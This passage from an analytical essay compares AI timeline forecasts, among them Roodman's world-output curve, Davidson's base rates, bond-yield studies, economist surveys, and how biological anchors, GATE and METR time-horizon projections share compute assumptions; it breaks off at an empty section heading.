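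When Epoch AI released GATE, it warned against reading the outputs as precise predictions, and it describes them in its documentation as conditional forecasts. They depend on the strong assumptions that every task becomes automatable with enough compute and that AI can replace human labor everywhere without robots or other equipment. But GATE also leaves out any contribution from AI to science outside computing, which would raise growth. In an outside review, the economist Golub called GATE's assumptions about adjustment costs controversial, but valued having something specific to argue about.

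GATE is therefore useful for studying whether partial automation could cause very fast growth despite bottlenecks. It is much less useful for predicting when human-level AI will arrive, because the training requirement is one of the model's inputs.

### Twelve thousand years of output

Roodman (2020), in *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, used no data about AI. He took estimates of gross world product, the total output of the world economy, from 10,000 BCE to 2019 and looked for a pattern. Steady exponential growth fits this history badly, because early doublings took thousands of years and the latest took 19. A curve in which growth speeds up as the economy gets larger fits much better. The figures Roodman gives for this curve imply that

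yearly growth rate ≈ 1.79 / (2047 − year)

so growth doubles whenever output rises about 3.5 times. In 2047 the formula divides by zero and output becomes infinite, which of course can't happen.

Roodman hoped that adding randomness would soften this result. He built a version in which chance events push output up or down, as the Black Death and the world wars did, and ran it thousands of times. The median year for infinite output was still 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. The chance that output never became infinite was about 1 in 10^69. That range accounts for random events and imprecise fitting, but it assumes that the curve has the right shape, which most critics doubt.

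In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a similar curve to world population and announced, apparently as a joke, that it would become infinite on Friday, November 13, 2026, which was last month. Population growth instead peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and had fallen by half by the time Roodman wrote.

The quality of the ancient data is a concern, because nobody measured world output in 5000 BCE and the first two points in the series are 5,000 years apart. Roodman argues that historians can estimate output from population because most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800. His starting figure of $1.6 billion is 4 million people times $400 each. The early part of the curve is therefore really a population estimate, but the errors may not matter much for the fit. Output has grown about 46,000-fold since 5000 BCE, so an error of a factor of two in the first figure would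 hardly change the overall shape.

The recent slowdown is a more serious objection. Roodman tested his model by fitting it only to the data before each date and checking where the next real figure fell among the simulated ones. Output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th percentile, and all four figures since 1990 were low. If the model were right, high and low results would be mixed at random. Roodman replies that history contains other slowdowns, and each ended in a burst of innovation such as the Enlightenment. He doesn't claim to know whether this one is different.

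The slowdown has a large effect on the date. For 2019 the formula above gives growth of about 6.4%, but the economy had actually grown at about 3.7% a year since 2000. If we keep the rule that growth doubles whenever output rises 3.5 times, but start from the actual growth rate, the date of infinite output moves from 2047 to about 2068, and the date when growth reaches 30% a year moves from about 2040 to about 2061. The forecast therefore depends on whether the forecaster trusts the long trend or the last few decades, and we can't tell from the data which is the better guide.

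Roodman also defends the curve with theory. In the standard growth model of the 1950s, technology improves at a fixed rate that nothing in the economy affects, which builds in steady growth. Roodman lets people invest in technology as they do in factories. Suppose an economy has one unit each of labor, capital, skills and technology and produces one unit of output. In a generation it doubles all four. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to four. Four times the output funds four times the investment, so in the next generation all four inputs triple and output rises ninefold, to 36. Growth keeps speeding up until something outside the model stops it. When Roodman added natural resources that a growing economy uses up, the same process ended in collapse. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth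 rate*, treats this as a sign that the world economy is unstable over the long run.

This theory also suggests why growth stopped speeding up. For most of history, more output meant more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas. Richer societies now have fewer children, so extra output no longer produces extra inventors. AI could restore the loop, because an economy can turn output into more chips and run more AI researchers on them. But in that case the historical curve describes what growth would look like after human-level AI arrives. We can't use it to predict when AI will arrive, because the curve has growth speeding up continuously, while actual growth would need AI before it could speed up again.

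### Counting failed attempts

A base rate is how often something happens in comparable cases. Nobody has built human-level AI, so its base rate has to be estimated from past failures. In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, Davidson (2021) treated the search for it as a series of trials that have all failed so far, and asked how likely the next one is to succeed. He defined success as a program that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human, for no more money.

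The oldest method for this kind of problem is Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try after n failures in a row. Applied to years of AI research, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Those estimates would have been unreasonably high in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field.

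Davidson replaced it with a family of rules that have four inputs. The forecaster chooses the chance of success on the first trial, f, and the number of "virtual successes", v, which sets how strongly each failure counts. After n failures the chance for the next trial is

v / (v/f + n)

The other two inputs are the date when the trials start and what counts as a trial. Suppose, as an example, that f is 1 in 300, v is 1 and every year since 1956 is a trial. After 65 failures, the chance for 2021 is 1 in 365, and the cumulative chance is about 4% by 2036 and 18% by 2100. Davidson's central estimates, the 8% and 20% in Karnofsky's table, average over several choices.

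The definition of a trial matters most for independence. If each calendar year is a trial, the forecast uses no information about computing. Davidson also considered trials that measure research effort, and in some versions a trial is a fixed percentage rise in the compute used to train the largest systems. A decade in which compute grows a thousandfold then has three times as many trials as one in which it grows tenfold. This seems a sensible way to measure research effort, but it makes the forecast depend on a compute projection, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't need one.

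Using so little information made the method a useful check in 2021. In late 2026, a forecast based only on the fact that AI hasn't succeeded yet leaves out the time horizons, the automated proofs and METR's measurements at Anthropic. Base rates can still correct a forecaster who starts at 90% for no particular reason, but recent evidence should now outweigh them.

### What bond prices could reveal

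If investors' expectations about AI showed up in market prices, those prices would give us a forecast from a very different source, since investors have money at stake and most have probably never read a timeline report. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that these expectations should show up in real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates.

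Suppose people expect AI to make them much richer in 20 years. An extra dollar will then matter less to them than it does today, so they will want to borrow now and save less. Lenders can charge more, and real rates rise. If people instead expect AI to kill everyone, saving is pointless, and rates rise again. In the simplest version,

real rate ≈ impatience + a × expected growth + yearly chance of extinction − a term for caution

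where a measures how quickly extra money loses its value as people get richer. The last term covers saving against an uncertain future. Real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low, and Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that period or markets were badly underestimating it. They also found that across countries, higher medium-term real rates go with higher expected and actual growth.

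In the extreme case, a bond is worthless to its owner in a transformed world, because everyone is either dead or so rich that the money doesn't matter. If the chance of transformation before the bond matures in N years is p, its price should fall by the fraction p, and its yield (the yearly return to a buyer who holds it to maturity) should rise by −ln(1 − p)/N.

| Chance of transformation before the bond matures | Rise in 10-year yield (points) | Rise in 30-year yield (points) |
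|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| 25% | 2.9 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 6.9 | 2.3 |

The argument from low interest rates is much stronger against short timelines than against long ones. If investors saw a 50% chance of transformation within ten years, ten-year yields would be obviously higher. A 10% chance within 30 years would add only 0.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield, and government borrowing or central bank policy could easily hide that. So low long-term rates did not rule out a modest chance of transformative AI by mid-century.

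Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded at the end of March, covers why Silicon Valley's growth expectations aren't showing up yet in interest rates. By then, rates had not risen by anything close to the seven points in the table, although many people at AI companies expected transformation well within ten years.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, tested the argument by examining US government bond yields around 30 major model releases by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. On the simple theory, an impressive release should raise long-term yields. Instead, yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around releases after which Metaculus forecasters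 moved their predicted date for AGI earlier.

A lot of other news arrives in any six-week period, so Andrews and Farboodi checked whether chance could explain the pattern. They compared the release dates with randomly chosen dates in the same year, dropped up to three releases at a time, and controlled for economic surprises and market volatility. The falls around good-news releases appeared in every check, though they were not always statistically significant. Andrews and Farboodi also describe a follow-up study by Björkegren, which found the same fall around releases of closed models but a rise around releases of models that anyone can download. It's hard to see why investors would draw opposite conclusions about the long-run future from these two kinds of release, so I treat the pattern as suggestive for now.

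If the falls are real, the simple theory implies that the average release lowered investors' forecast of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or their estimate of the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or unlimited abundance, by about 0.1 percentage points. Investors may have concluded that AI was safer or less revolutionary than they had feared, but it seems strange that they would conclude this mostly from releases that made other forecasters expect AGI sooner.

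Other theories explain how AI could speed up growth without raising interest rates. AI profits may go mainly to people who already own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to be no better off. Rich owners may save most of their gains and buy bonds. AI growth may also make the US government more likely to pay its debts. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper with an economic model in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. In the model, the extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises from 6% to more than 20%.

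Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) raised a more basic objection, that economic growth "is not really one thing". Interest rates depend on how much people will value an extra dollar later. If AI brought expensive treatments that added decades of healthy life, people might save more to afford them.

So a fall in yields is consistent with investors expecting either very fast growth or nothing unusual. Andrews and Farboodi conclude only that investors seem to take the possibility of transformative AI seriously, and say that their data can't distinguish between the explanations. Until economists agree on whether AI should raise or lower interest rates, forecasters can't infer a date for transformative AI from bond prices. But bond prices do make it harder to believe all at once that investors are well informed, that the simple theory is right, and that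 AI will probably transform the economy within ten years.

### What economists expect

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists directly for numerical forecasts in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study by the Forecasting Research Institute and academic economists. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy organizations, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, so it got far more thought than most AI surveys, but only about 3% of the experts invited finished it.

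Each respondent gave an overall forecast of US economic growth and separate forecasts for slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems surpass people at most cognitive and physical tasks, do years of research in months or days, and run robots that can work in any home or factory. The scenarios describe what AI can do as cheaply and reliably as people, whether or not anyone has adopted it.

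The median economist expected growth of 2.5% a year overall, slightly above the 2.0% typical of official medium-run forecasts. The answers for the late 2040s, assuming that the rapid scenario had come true by 2030, were as follows:

| Group | Median growth, 2045–2049 | Median 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Economists | 3.5% | 1.0–7.0% |
| Superforecasters | 4.0% | 1.0–7.0% |
| AI experts | 5.3% | 2.3–9.3% |
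| General public | 4.5% | 2.5–7.1% |

Karger and colleagues sum up the experts' forecast as growth of around 4%, a rate the US also saw in the years after the Second World War. The experts also expect the share of adults who work or are looking for work to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050, with AI responsible for about half of the fall, or roughly 10 million jobs.

These numbers are very far from GATE's. Even with all three pessimistic changes, GATE projects that the world economy will grow 12% a year when AI can do 40% of tasks, and the rapid scenario describes AI that can do most tasks. The economists pointed to slow adoption, which GATE largely leaves out, as well as aging populations, policy responses, infrastructure shortages and the long delays before past technologies showed up in the statistics. GATE's builders added bottlenecks to a standard model and still got rapid growth, so they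 find the confident skeptics hard to understand.

I find it hard to explain the economists' median forecast of 3.5% growth in the late 2040s by slow adoption alone. By then, cheap robots would have been able to do most physical work for fifteen to twenty years, and many firms would presumably have bought some. Slow adoption explains low growth in 2030 much more easily. Some respondents may also have doubted the scenario or expected governments to restrict AI, and the median could reflect any mixture of these.

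Karger and colleagues also found that economists disagreed about growth mostly because they disagreed about how large AI's effects would be if rapid progress came, rather than how likely that progress was. This contradicts the economist Tom Cunningham, who had argued that forecasters broadly agree on the economics and differ over whether very capable AI will arrive.

The average economist gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. If that scenario would add one percentage point to growth, raising its chance to 50% adds only 0.36 points to the overall forecast. But if two economists agree on the 14% and one expects 3.5% growth in that scenario while the other expects 20%, their overall forecasts differ by 2.3 points. When most people expect small effects, their growth forecasts depend little on AI's arrival date.

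An economist's growth forecast therefore gives very little information about the date of human-level AI. Someone could be certain that AI will surpass people at most tasks by 2030 and still forecast 3.5% growth for the 2040s. The scenario probabilities are closer to a timeline forecast, but respondents predicted which scenario a panel of experts would choose, as in LEAP. The study also overlaps with the other economic work, since Halperin co-wrote it and Open Philanthropy funded it.

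## How much each forecast rests on shared assumptions about computing power

The table below shows where five forecasts that calculate a date got their main numbers. The Direct Approach entry refers to Epoch AI's 2023 interactive calculator based on that method.

| Forecast | Training requirement | Price-performance | Spending on the largest run | Algorithmic progress | Data in common with others |
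|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors (2020) | Brains and evolution | Past trend, doubling every 2.5 years | Fast growth up to a ceiling | About 30% a year | Study of image-recognition systems |
| Full Takeoff Model (2023) | Biological anchors | Depends on research spending | Speeds up once investors see AI's potential | Starts at the biological anchors rate | Same study, through biological anchors |
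| Direct Approach (2023) | Scaling laws for language models | Epoch AI's projection | Grows 34–91% a year | 1.6 to 4.5 times a year | Epoch AI's research |
| GATE (2025) | Biological anchors | Depends on research spending | Set by the model's planner | Starts at about twofold a year | Epoch AI's research, same image study |
| AI Futures Model (2025) | METR's time horizons | Part of one compute projection | Part of one compute projection | Depends on researchers, AI labor and experiments | METR's tasks |

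The training requirement is the clearest example of a shared assumption, because two economic models, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE, both base it on Cotra's biological estimate. Davidson made two changes to Cotra's distribution for the Full Takeoff Model. He set the requirement for AI that can do every cognitive task ten times higher than Cotra's requirement for transformative AI, and he lowered from 10% to 4% the chance that even evolution's total compute wouldn't be enough. His median was about 10^36 FLOP. GATE's default requirement and the range Epoch AI allows for it, 10^33 to 10^41 FLOP, also come from Cotra.

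Some of the same people also contributed to several of these forecasts. Epoch AI's staff programmed the Full Takeoff Model and later built GATE. Davidson thanks Cotra, Karnofsky, Kokotajlo and Lifland for feedback, and the last two later built the AI Futures Model. Their group, the AI Futures Project, disagrees with Cotra about the computing requirement, though. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) argues that extrapolating AI's measured abilities is now better evidence than comparing computers with brains.

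Davidson also published forecast dates from both his model and Cotra's at three different compute requirements, so we can see how changing this shared assumption affects each forecast.

| Training requirement | Biological anchors | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 2062 | 2050 |

Raising the requirement a millionfold delays Cotra's date by 19 years and Davidson's by 12. (Davidson's date moves less partly because he also widened the gap between partial and full automation, which lets AI start helping with research earlier.)

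Suppose Cotra's compute requirement is typically off by three orders of magnitude, and everything else in each model adds an unrelated error of about five years (a made-up figure). The errors of the two dates would then have a correlation of about 0.68, so the two forecasts would count as roughly 1.2 independent ones. If the requirement is typically off by only one order of magnitude, the correlation falls to about 0.2. The agreement between the two models is therefore weaker evidence when we trust the requirement less, and GATE's range for the requirement covers eight orders of magnitude.

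Astral Codex Ten defends the requirement by noting that Cotra's date barely changes if we keep only the most plausible comparison, a brain-sized network that has to plan over hours or days. This is a fair reply to the complaint that some of the comparisons were silly, but the most plausible one could still be wrong. *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions*, an outside review of Davidson's report, doubts brain comparisons altogether. The reviewer wouldn't have been surprised if artificial networks could match the brain with 1% as many connections, which would have put human-level AI within about a factor of ten of systems that already existed.

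### The same wrong number in two forecasts

In 2025, John Crox compared Davidson's assumptions with Epoch AI's measurements of what had happened since. According to Astral Codex Ten, most of his corrections also apply to Cotra. Both forecasters were close on spending and chip prices, but they ignored that companies were making training runs longer, and they assumed algorithmic progress of about 30% a year when the measured rate was about 200%. Overall, they expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, and it grew 10.7-fold.

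We can see which mistake mattered most by correcting one part of the growth rate at a time in the earlier example, which starts in 2020 with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude.

| What we correct | Yearly growth in effective compute | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.6 times | 2042 |
| Physical compute only | 4.6 times | 2038 |
| Algorithmic progress only | 8.3 times | 2033 |
| Both | 10.7 times | 2032 |

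Algorithmic progress accounts for most of the error. This matters for independence because critics of biological anchors had mostly worried about other assumptions. The blogger Nostalgebraist, for example, argued that the whole model depended on chips continuing to get cheaper, and mentioned algorithmic progress almost as an aside. Chips did keep getting cheaper at about the expected rate. A check of Cotra's and Davidson's forecasts for a shared mistake about chip prices would have found nothing wrong, and both dates would still have been too late.

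Cotra based her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly on one study. Hernandez and Brown (2020) retrained six image-recognition systems released between 2012 and 2019 and measured how much compute each needed to match AlexNet, the best-known system of 2012. The amount fell 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra chose a slower rate, reasoning that researchers can aim directly at a narrow, well-defined benchmark but could not yet aim at a transformative system, which might also need separate advances in vision, language and movement. She also said that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

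Two errors made the estimate too low. The image study gave a rate far below 200%, and Cotra's adjustment lowered it further. Measured in orders of magnitude, about 70% of the shortfall came from the study and about 30% from her adjustment.

Davidson noted that most measurements in specific fields implied that algorithms become twice as efficient every one to two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming 2.5 years, as a conservative choice for AGI. He estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring AGI forward by two to five years, so he knew the choice mattered. Following Cotra wasn't unreasonable, since she was a colleague who had already thought about the question, but it means the two forecasts share one person's guess as well as a dataset.

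The outside reviewer explained why the image study was a poor guide. Davidson's model multiplies compute by a factor for better algorithms, so an improvement is worth the same at any scale. The reviewer thought that better algorithms gain more as training runs grow. In one comparison, between an older kind of language network and the transformers that replaced it, the old network needed compute in proportion to the transformer's compute raised to the power 1.18. Going from a run of 10^24 FLOP to one of 10^36 FLOP would then make the transformer's advantage larger by

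(10^12)^0.18 ≈ 150

Three such changes before human-level AI would together amount to a factor of several million that Davidson's method misses. These numbers come from a single architectural change, so they are weak evidence, but the direction was right. Later research found that measured algorithmic progress can differ tenfold between easy tasks, where researchers have already made the simple improvements, and hard tasks at the frontier.

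Treating uncertain numbers as fixed made the error worse. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, complained that Cotra's biological anchors model used single values instead of ranges for the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in compute prices. Astral Codex Ten notes that the model gave less than a 10% chance of timelines as short as today's typical estimates.

Crox made two changes to the interactive version of Davidson's model, whose default settings gave 2040. Using Epoch AI's faster growth rates alone moved the date to late 2034. Cutting the training requirement from 10^36 to about 2 × 10^32 FLOP alone moved it to 2032. Crox got the lower requirement by assuming that the AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks, then adding the extra compute that Davidson thought was needed to get from there to 100%. Both changes together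 moved the date to late 2028, and Crox's overall estimate, averaging over faster and slower scenarios, was about 2030. The faster growth rates therefore don't account for the whole move to 2030, although the retelling on Astral Codex Ten gives that impression.

The compute requirement therefore moved the forecast date more than the growth rates did, and it rested on weaker evidence. Crox admitted that the 2.5% figure was hard to support with data. If the correct figure were 1%, the requirement would be several times higher.

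Several current forecasts also share a newer source, Epoch AI, which supplied the growth rates for Crox's rerun and built both the Direct Approach and GATE. Its data are better than those from a 2020 study of image recognition, but an error in its estimate of algorithmic progress would make these forecasts wrong together, as happened with Cotra's and Davidson's. Some critics think the estimate is too high because it doesn't separate running existing models more efficiently from making new ones better.

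### The compute assumption inside the time-horizon trend

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) argue in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* that extrapolating METR's time-horizon trend to a date implicitly assumes continued growth in compute, even though it requires no explicit forecast about chips. Horizons grew steadily from 2019 to 2025, but so did the compute that companies used to achieve them.

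The derivation uses the time horizon (Y), the compute used for training (C), the multiplier from better algorithms (A), and the compute used for research experiments (E).

1. The time horizon depends only on effective compute, so Y = F(A × C) for some function F.
2. Algorithms improve through experiments, so dA/dt is proportional to A^(1 − β) × E^λ. The number β describes how much harder new ideas become to find, and λ describes how much additional experiments help.
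3. From step 1, growth in Y = s × (growth in C + growth in A). Here s is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same.
4. From step 2, growth in A soon settles at (λ/β) × growth in E.
5. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, C and E both grow as fast as the total. Then

growth in Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × growth in research compute

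Time horizons and research compute both grew at constant rates, so the ratio of those rates, s, must have been constant too. If s stays constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of time horizons.

Whitfill and colleagues tested whether s is constant in two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with the same methods but very different amounts of compute. On a log scale, a single slope fit both families well over about four orders of magnitude. It explained about 91% of the variation within them, or 95% after correcting for how efficiently the developers had used their compute. Whitfill and colleagues don't treat this as decisive, because they tested only two families and the horizons seemed to level off somewhat at the top.

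OpenAI's own spending projections, as reported by The Information, follow the historical trend until about 2028 and then slow down. With these projections, the formula puts a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability the delay is seven years. Delays are longer for harder milestones because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown. In a version of the model where extra compute brings shrinking gains, even a one-week horizon is delayed by seven years, compared with two in the main version.

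GPT-6 Astra has since reached a horizon of about a work week, so the version with shrinking gains was too pessimistic. The main version hasn't really been tested yet, because the slowdown it predicts doesn't begin until about 2028.

The same formula shows that the trend line and the compute forecast, which use different data, both depend on the price of compute. Suppose research compute grows fourfold a year and cheaper chips supply a factor of 1.35 of that. If chips stopped getting cheaper and spending didn't change, growth in compute would fall by about 22%, and a horizon that had doubled every seven months would take about nine months to double. In a compute forecast with a gap of 12 orders of magnitude, growth would fall from a factor of 3.6 a year to about 2.7, and the wait would go from about 22 years to 28. The remaining wait would be roughly 30% longer in both cases, so both forecasts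 would be too early for the same reason.

Step 2 is the weak point in the derivation because it assumes that only compute improves algorithms. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI does the research and progress speeds up without more chips. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge this, and in an appendix they add human researchers to the equation. They find that halving compute growth would then cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. This result uses an estimate that labor accounts for about two thirds of the research input at OpenAI, and it assumes that staff numbers keep growing by a factor of 1.6 each year.

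That seems to support the formula, but it depends on research labor growing at the pace of hiring. Under the appendix's equation, research labor would have to grow about 6.7-fold a year to cancel a drop in compute growth from fourfold to twofold a year. No company could hire that fast, but AI systems might supply the labor. Cotra estimated in November 2026 that AI was already multiplying research labor at Anthropic about tenfold.

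Time horizons have recently been doubling about every 3.6 months, roughly twice as fast as in the 2019–2025 record. If the formula linking them to research compute still holds, research compute must also be growing about twice as fast in orders of magnitude. Otherwise, something the formula leaves out is speeding up algorithms. METR's guess that AI accounts for around 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests that the missing factor is AI itself. Time horizons probably still depend heavily on compute, because AI systems that do research run on chips and need chips for their experiments. But forecasters should no longer assume that time horizons and compute will grow in strict proportion.

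### Superforecasters and their own inputs

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022 allows a similar test of forecasts based on judgment. Over four months, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered many forecasting questions about catastrophic risks, some of which match inputs to compute models. Hadshar entered those answers into Epoch AI's Direct Approach calculator and compared the results with the same groups' direct forecasts of transformative AI.

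| | Epoch AI's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from better algorithms | 1.6–4.5 times | 1.2–1.6 times | 1.4–1.7 times |
| Yearly growth in spending | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Cost of the largest training run | $60 million | $35 million | $60 million |
| Calculated median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Calculated chance by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
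| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters rated transformative AI by 2070 very unlikely, but a calculation from their own numbers gives a probability slightly above 50%. The calculated odds are almost 30 times as high as the odds they gave directly.

The superforecasters may have made an independent judgment. They supplied only the three inputs in the table. The rest, including the training requirement, came from Epoch AI, and nobody had asked them whether they believed that enough compute would produce transformative AI. Their written arguments suggest that many had doubts. They mentioned that scaling laws might fail, training data might run out, and governments might deliberately slow AI down. Someone who takes these possibilities seriously can expect plenty of compute and still give transformative AI a low probability. The choice of training requirement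 matters even among people who accept the general approach. With the same forecasters' inputs, biological anchors gives about 35% by 2070, which is 18 points lower than the Direct Approach.

The other reading is that the answers are inconsistent. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* lists several examples. The direct question defined transformative AI as a year in which the world economy grows more than 15%, and superforecasters gave it a 3.75% chance by 2070. In the same survey, they gave growth above 15% only a 3% chance by 2100, although it must be at least as likely by 2100 as by 2070. AI specialists contradicted themselves more, giving a 15% chance by 2070 and a 5% chance by 2100.

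Part of the gap arises because the Direct Approach is about AI that can do transformative work, while the direct question is about growth in the whole economy, and people can expect the first without the second. In the survey, superforecasters gave a 13% chance that AI able to cheaply replace human labor would exist by 2070. In the tournament itself, their median date was 2060 for a system that could pass a long Turing test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult Atari game.

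Changing the definition still leaves a gap of 13% against 53%, so the superforecasters clearly didn't derive their dates from their compute forecasts. This is evidence of independence in the narrow sense that an error in the compute numbers wouldn't carry over to their direct answers. But those answers changed a lot with the wording of the question, which suggests large errors of their own. They may therefore add little to a combined forecast, even if their errors are unrelated to those in the other inputs.

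The tournament teams' inputs, however, were far from independent. The question on algorithmic progress asked how much training efficiency would improve on ImageNet, the image collection used in the study that misled Cotra. Many teams extended the study's trend, and the lowest forecasts partly reflected a belief that researchers had lost interest in the benchmark, which is weak evidence about algorithms in general. One team also reported that its higher spending estimates followed Cotra. The same image study therefore helped produce estimates of algorithmic progress that were too low in at least three places: Cotra's report, Davidson's model and the tournament.

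Spending affected the calculated date most. The superforecasters expected it to grow about 6–11% a year, and some teams argued that the cost of the largest runs had flattened out. Companies have since multiplied their spending by about 2.5 each year. Cotra and Davidson did not make this mistake, so the errors were at least partly separate.

### What slower chips would do to survey dates

In its survey of AI researchers, AI Impacts asked how much less progress AI would have made if hardware had improved more slowly. Each answer is a rough measure of how much the respondent thinks AI progress depends on compute.

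Survey answers about how much past progress depended on hardware give us a date only if we assume that respondents expect future progress to depend on it equally. If hardware starts improving half as fast, a respondent who had expected the 2023 survey's 24-year wait for HLMI should now expect about 27 years if they believe such a slowdown would have reduced past progress by 10%, or 40 years if they believe it would have reduced it by 40%. Only the forecast based on the 10% answer would be almost independent of a chip-price forecast.

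This is a weaker test than rerunning a model, because respondents don't give a new HLMI date for a world with slower chips. Someone could think that hardware drove most past progress but expect new ideas to matter more from now on. Others may give a large percentage without connecting it to the date they gave a few minutes earlier, and the tournament forecasters apparently didn't make that connection either. The question also covers only hardware, so it would have missed the mistake about algorithms that put Cotra and Davidson so far off. A better version would give half the respondents a forecast of slower compute growth before asking for their HLMI date.

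Epoch AI's review of predictions of AI progress in 2025 found that people who expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) before 2030 also tended to predict higher benchmark scores than people who expected it later. This is what we'd expect if people base their long-term dates partly on the capability trends they see, which in turn depend on compute. It would also happen if some people are more optimistic about AI overall. Either way, an early survey date and an early trend-based date from the same person shouldn't count as two pieces of evidence.

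### From most to least dependent

Ranking the forecasts by how much an error about compute would change them mixes the usual categories of surveys, compute trends and economic models. The forecasts that would change least are the most independent, but they also contain the least information about when AI will arrive.

1. **Biological anchors, the Full Takeoff Model and GATE.** All three depend on Cotra's training requirement. Two of them are economic models, but as evidence about dates they belong with the compute forecasts.
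2. **The Direct Approach.** It gets its requirement from scaling laws, so it wouldn't share an error in the brain comparisons. An error in projected spending, chip prices or algorithmic progress would still move it a long way.
3. **The AI Futures Model and METR's time-horizon trend.** Both start from what AI can already do, so a wrong estimate of the total compute needed matters much less. Both would be too early if growth in compute slowed down unexpectedly, unless AI's own research made up the difference.
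4. **Surveys and forecasting platforms.** Respondents read about compute trends and the forecasts built on them, but the tournament shows that they don't necessarily use their own compute estimates when they choose a date. The dependence is probably moderate on average and must vary a great deal from person to person.
5. **Base rates that count growth in compute as attempts.** A slowdown would mean fewer attempts and a later date. The effect is limited because each attempt has only a small chance of success.
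6. **Economists' growth forecasts and bond prices.** Compute affects these only through what economists and investors believe about AI. Economists who expect modest growth even after rapid AI progress would hardly change their forecasts if chips improved more slowly.
7. **Base rates that count calendar years, and Roodman's extrapolation of world output.** Neither uses any number for chips, spending or algorithms, so a compute error can't affect them. Neither uses any evidence about what AI systems can do, either.

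## Whether the forecasts agree, and about what event

Even if the forecasts had independent errors, their agreement would count for little unless they were about the same event. The forecasts in Karnofsky's 2021 table were for different events, although they appeared to agree on the middle of the century. Sorting later forecasts by event helps separate real disagreement from differences in definition.

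### Ten forecasts in early 2023

In early 2023 Epoch AI reviewed the most influential timeline forecasts and divided them into those based on an explicit model and those based on judgment. Staff rated how much they trusted each one. The table gives the average weights, which add up to 1 within each group.

| Forecast | What it dates | Chance by 2050 | Median | Staff weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
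| **Models** | | | | |
| Biological anchors | Enough compute for transformative AI | 47% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Davidson's base rates | AI that can do virtually any cognitive task | 11% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | The next big jump in economic growth | 8% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights | The last discovery that AI needs | 8% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
| Brain emulation | A detailed simulation of a human brain | 25% | 2064 | 0.03 |
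| **Judgment** | | | | |
| Samotsvety | AI that passes a very demanding Turing test | 60% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | General AI, by the site's own tests | 63% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra's personal view | Transformative AI | 60% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky's personal view | Transformative AI | 44% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | HLMI | 40% | 2059 | 0.08 |

Samotsvety is a team with strong records in forecasting contests. The phase-transition model counts how many times the world economy doubled between past jumps in growth and uses that count to estimate when the next jump is due. The insights model assumes that major discoveries in AI keep coming at a steady pace and relies on a guess about what share of the necessary ones researchers have already made.

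The models disagreed, with probabilities for 2050 ranging from 8% to 47%. The weighted median was 2089 for the models and 2045 for the judgment forecasts. The staff also disagreed about the weights. One gave biological anchors a weight of 0.83 and base rates 0.08, while another gave them 0.42 and 0.50.

The judgment forecasts were much closer to biological anchors than to the base rates, and Samotsvety's history suggests why. Its forecasts moved much earlier after September 2022, and Epoch AI thinks a large factor was that its members shifted from models like base rates toward models like biological anchors. Its forecast of 2043 therefore partly reflects a decision to trust such models, so it can't serve as an independent check on them.

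One reader of the review wished it were easier to tell how independent the approaches were. Another pointed out that Cotra and Karnofsky influenced each other through conversation, and that forecasters at Metaculus and Samotsvety already took biological anchors into account. This reader saw an echo chamber and therefore gave base rates much more weight. That is a reasonable way to get a more independent input, but base rates are independent mostly because they ignore what AI can do.

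### The latest figures

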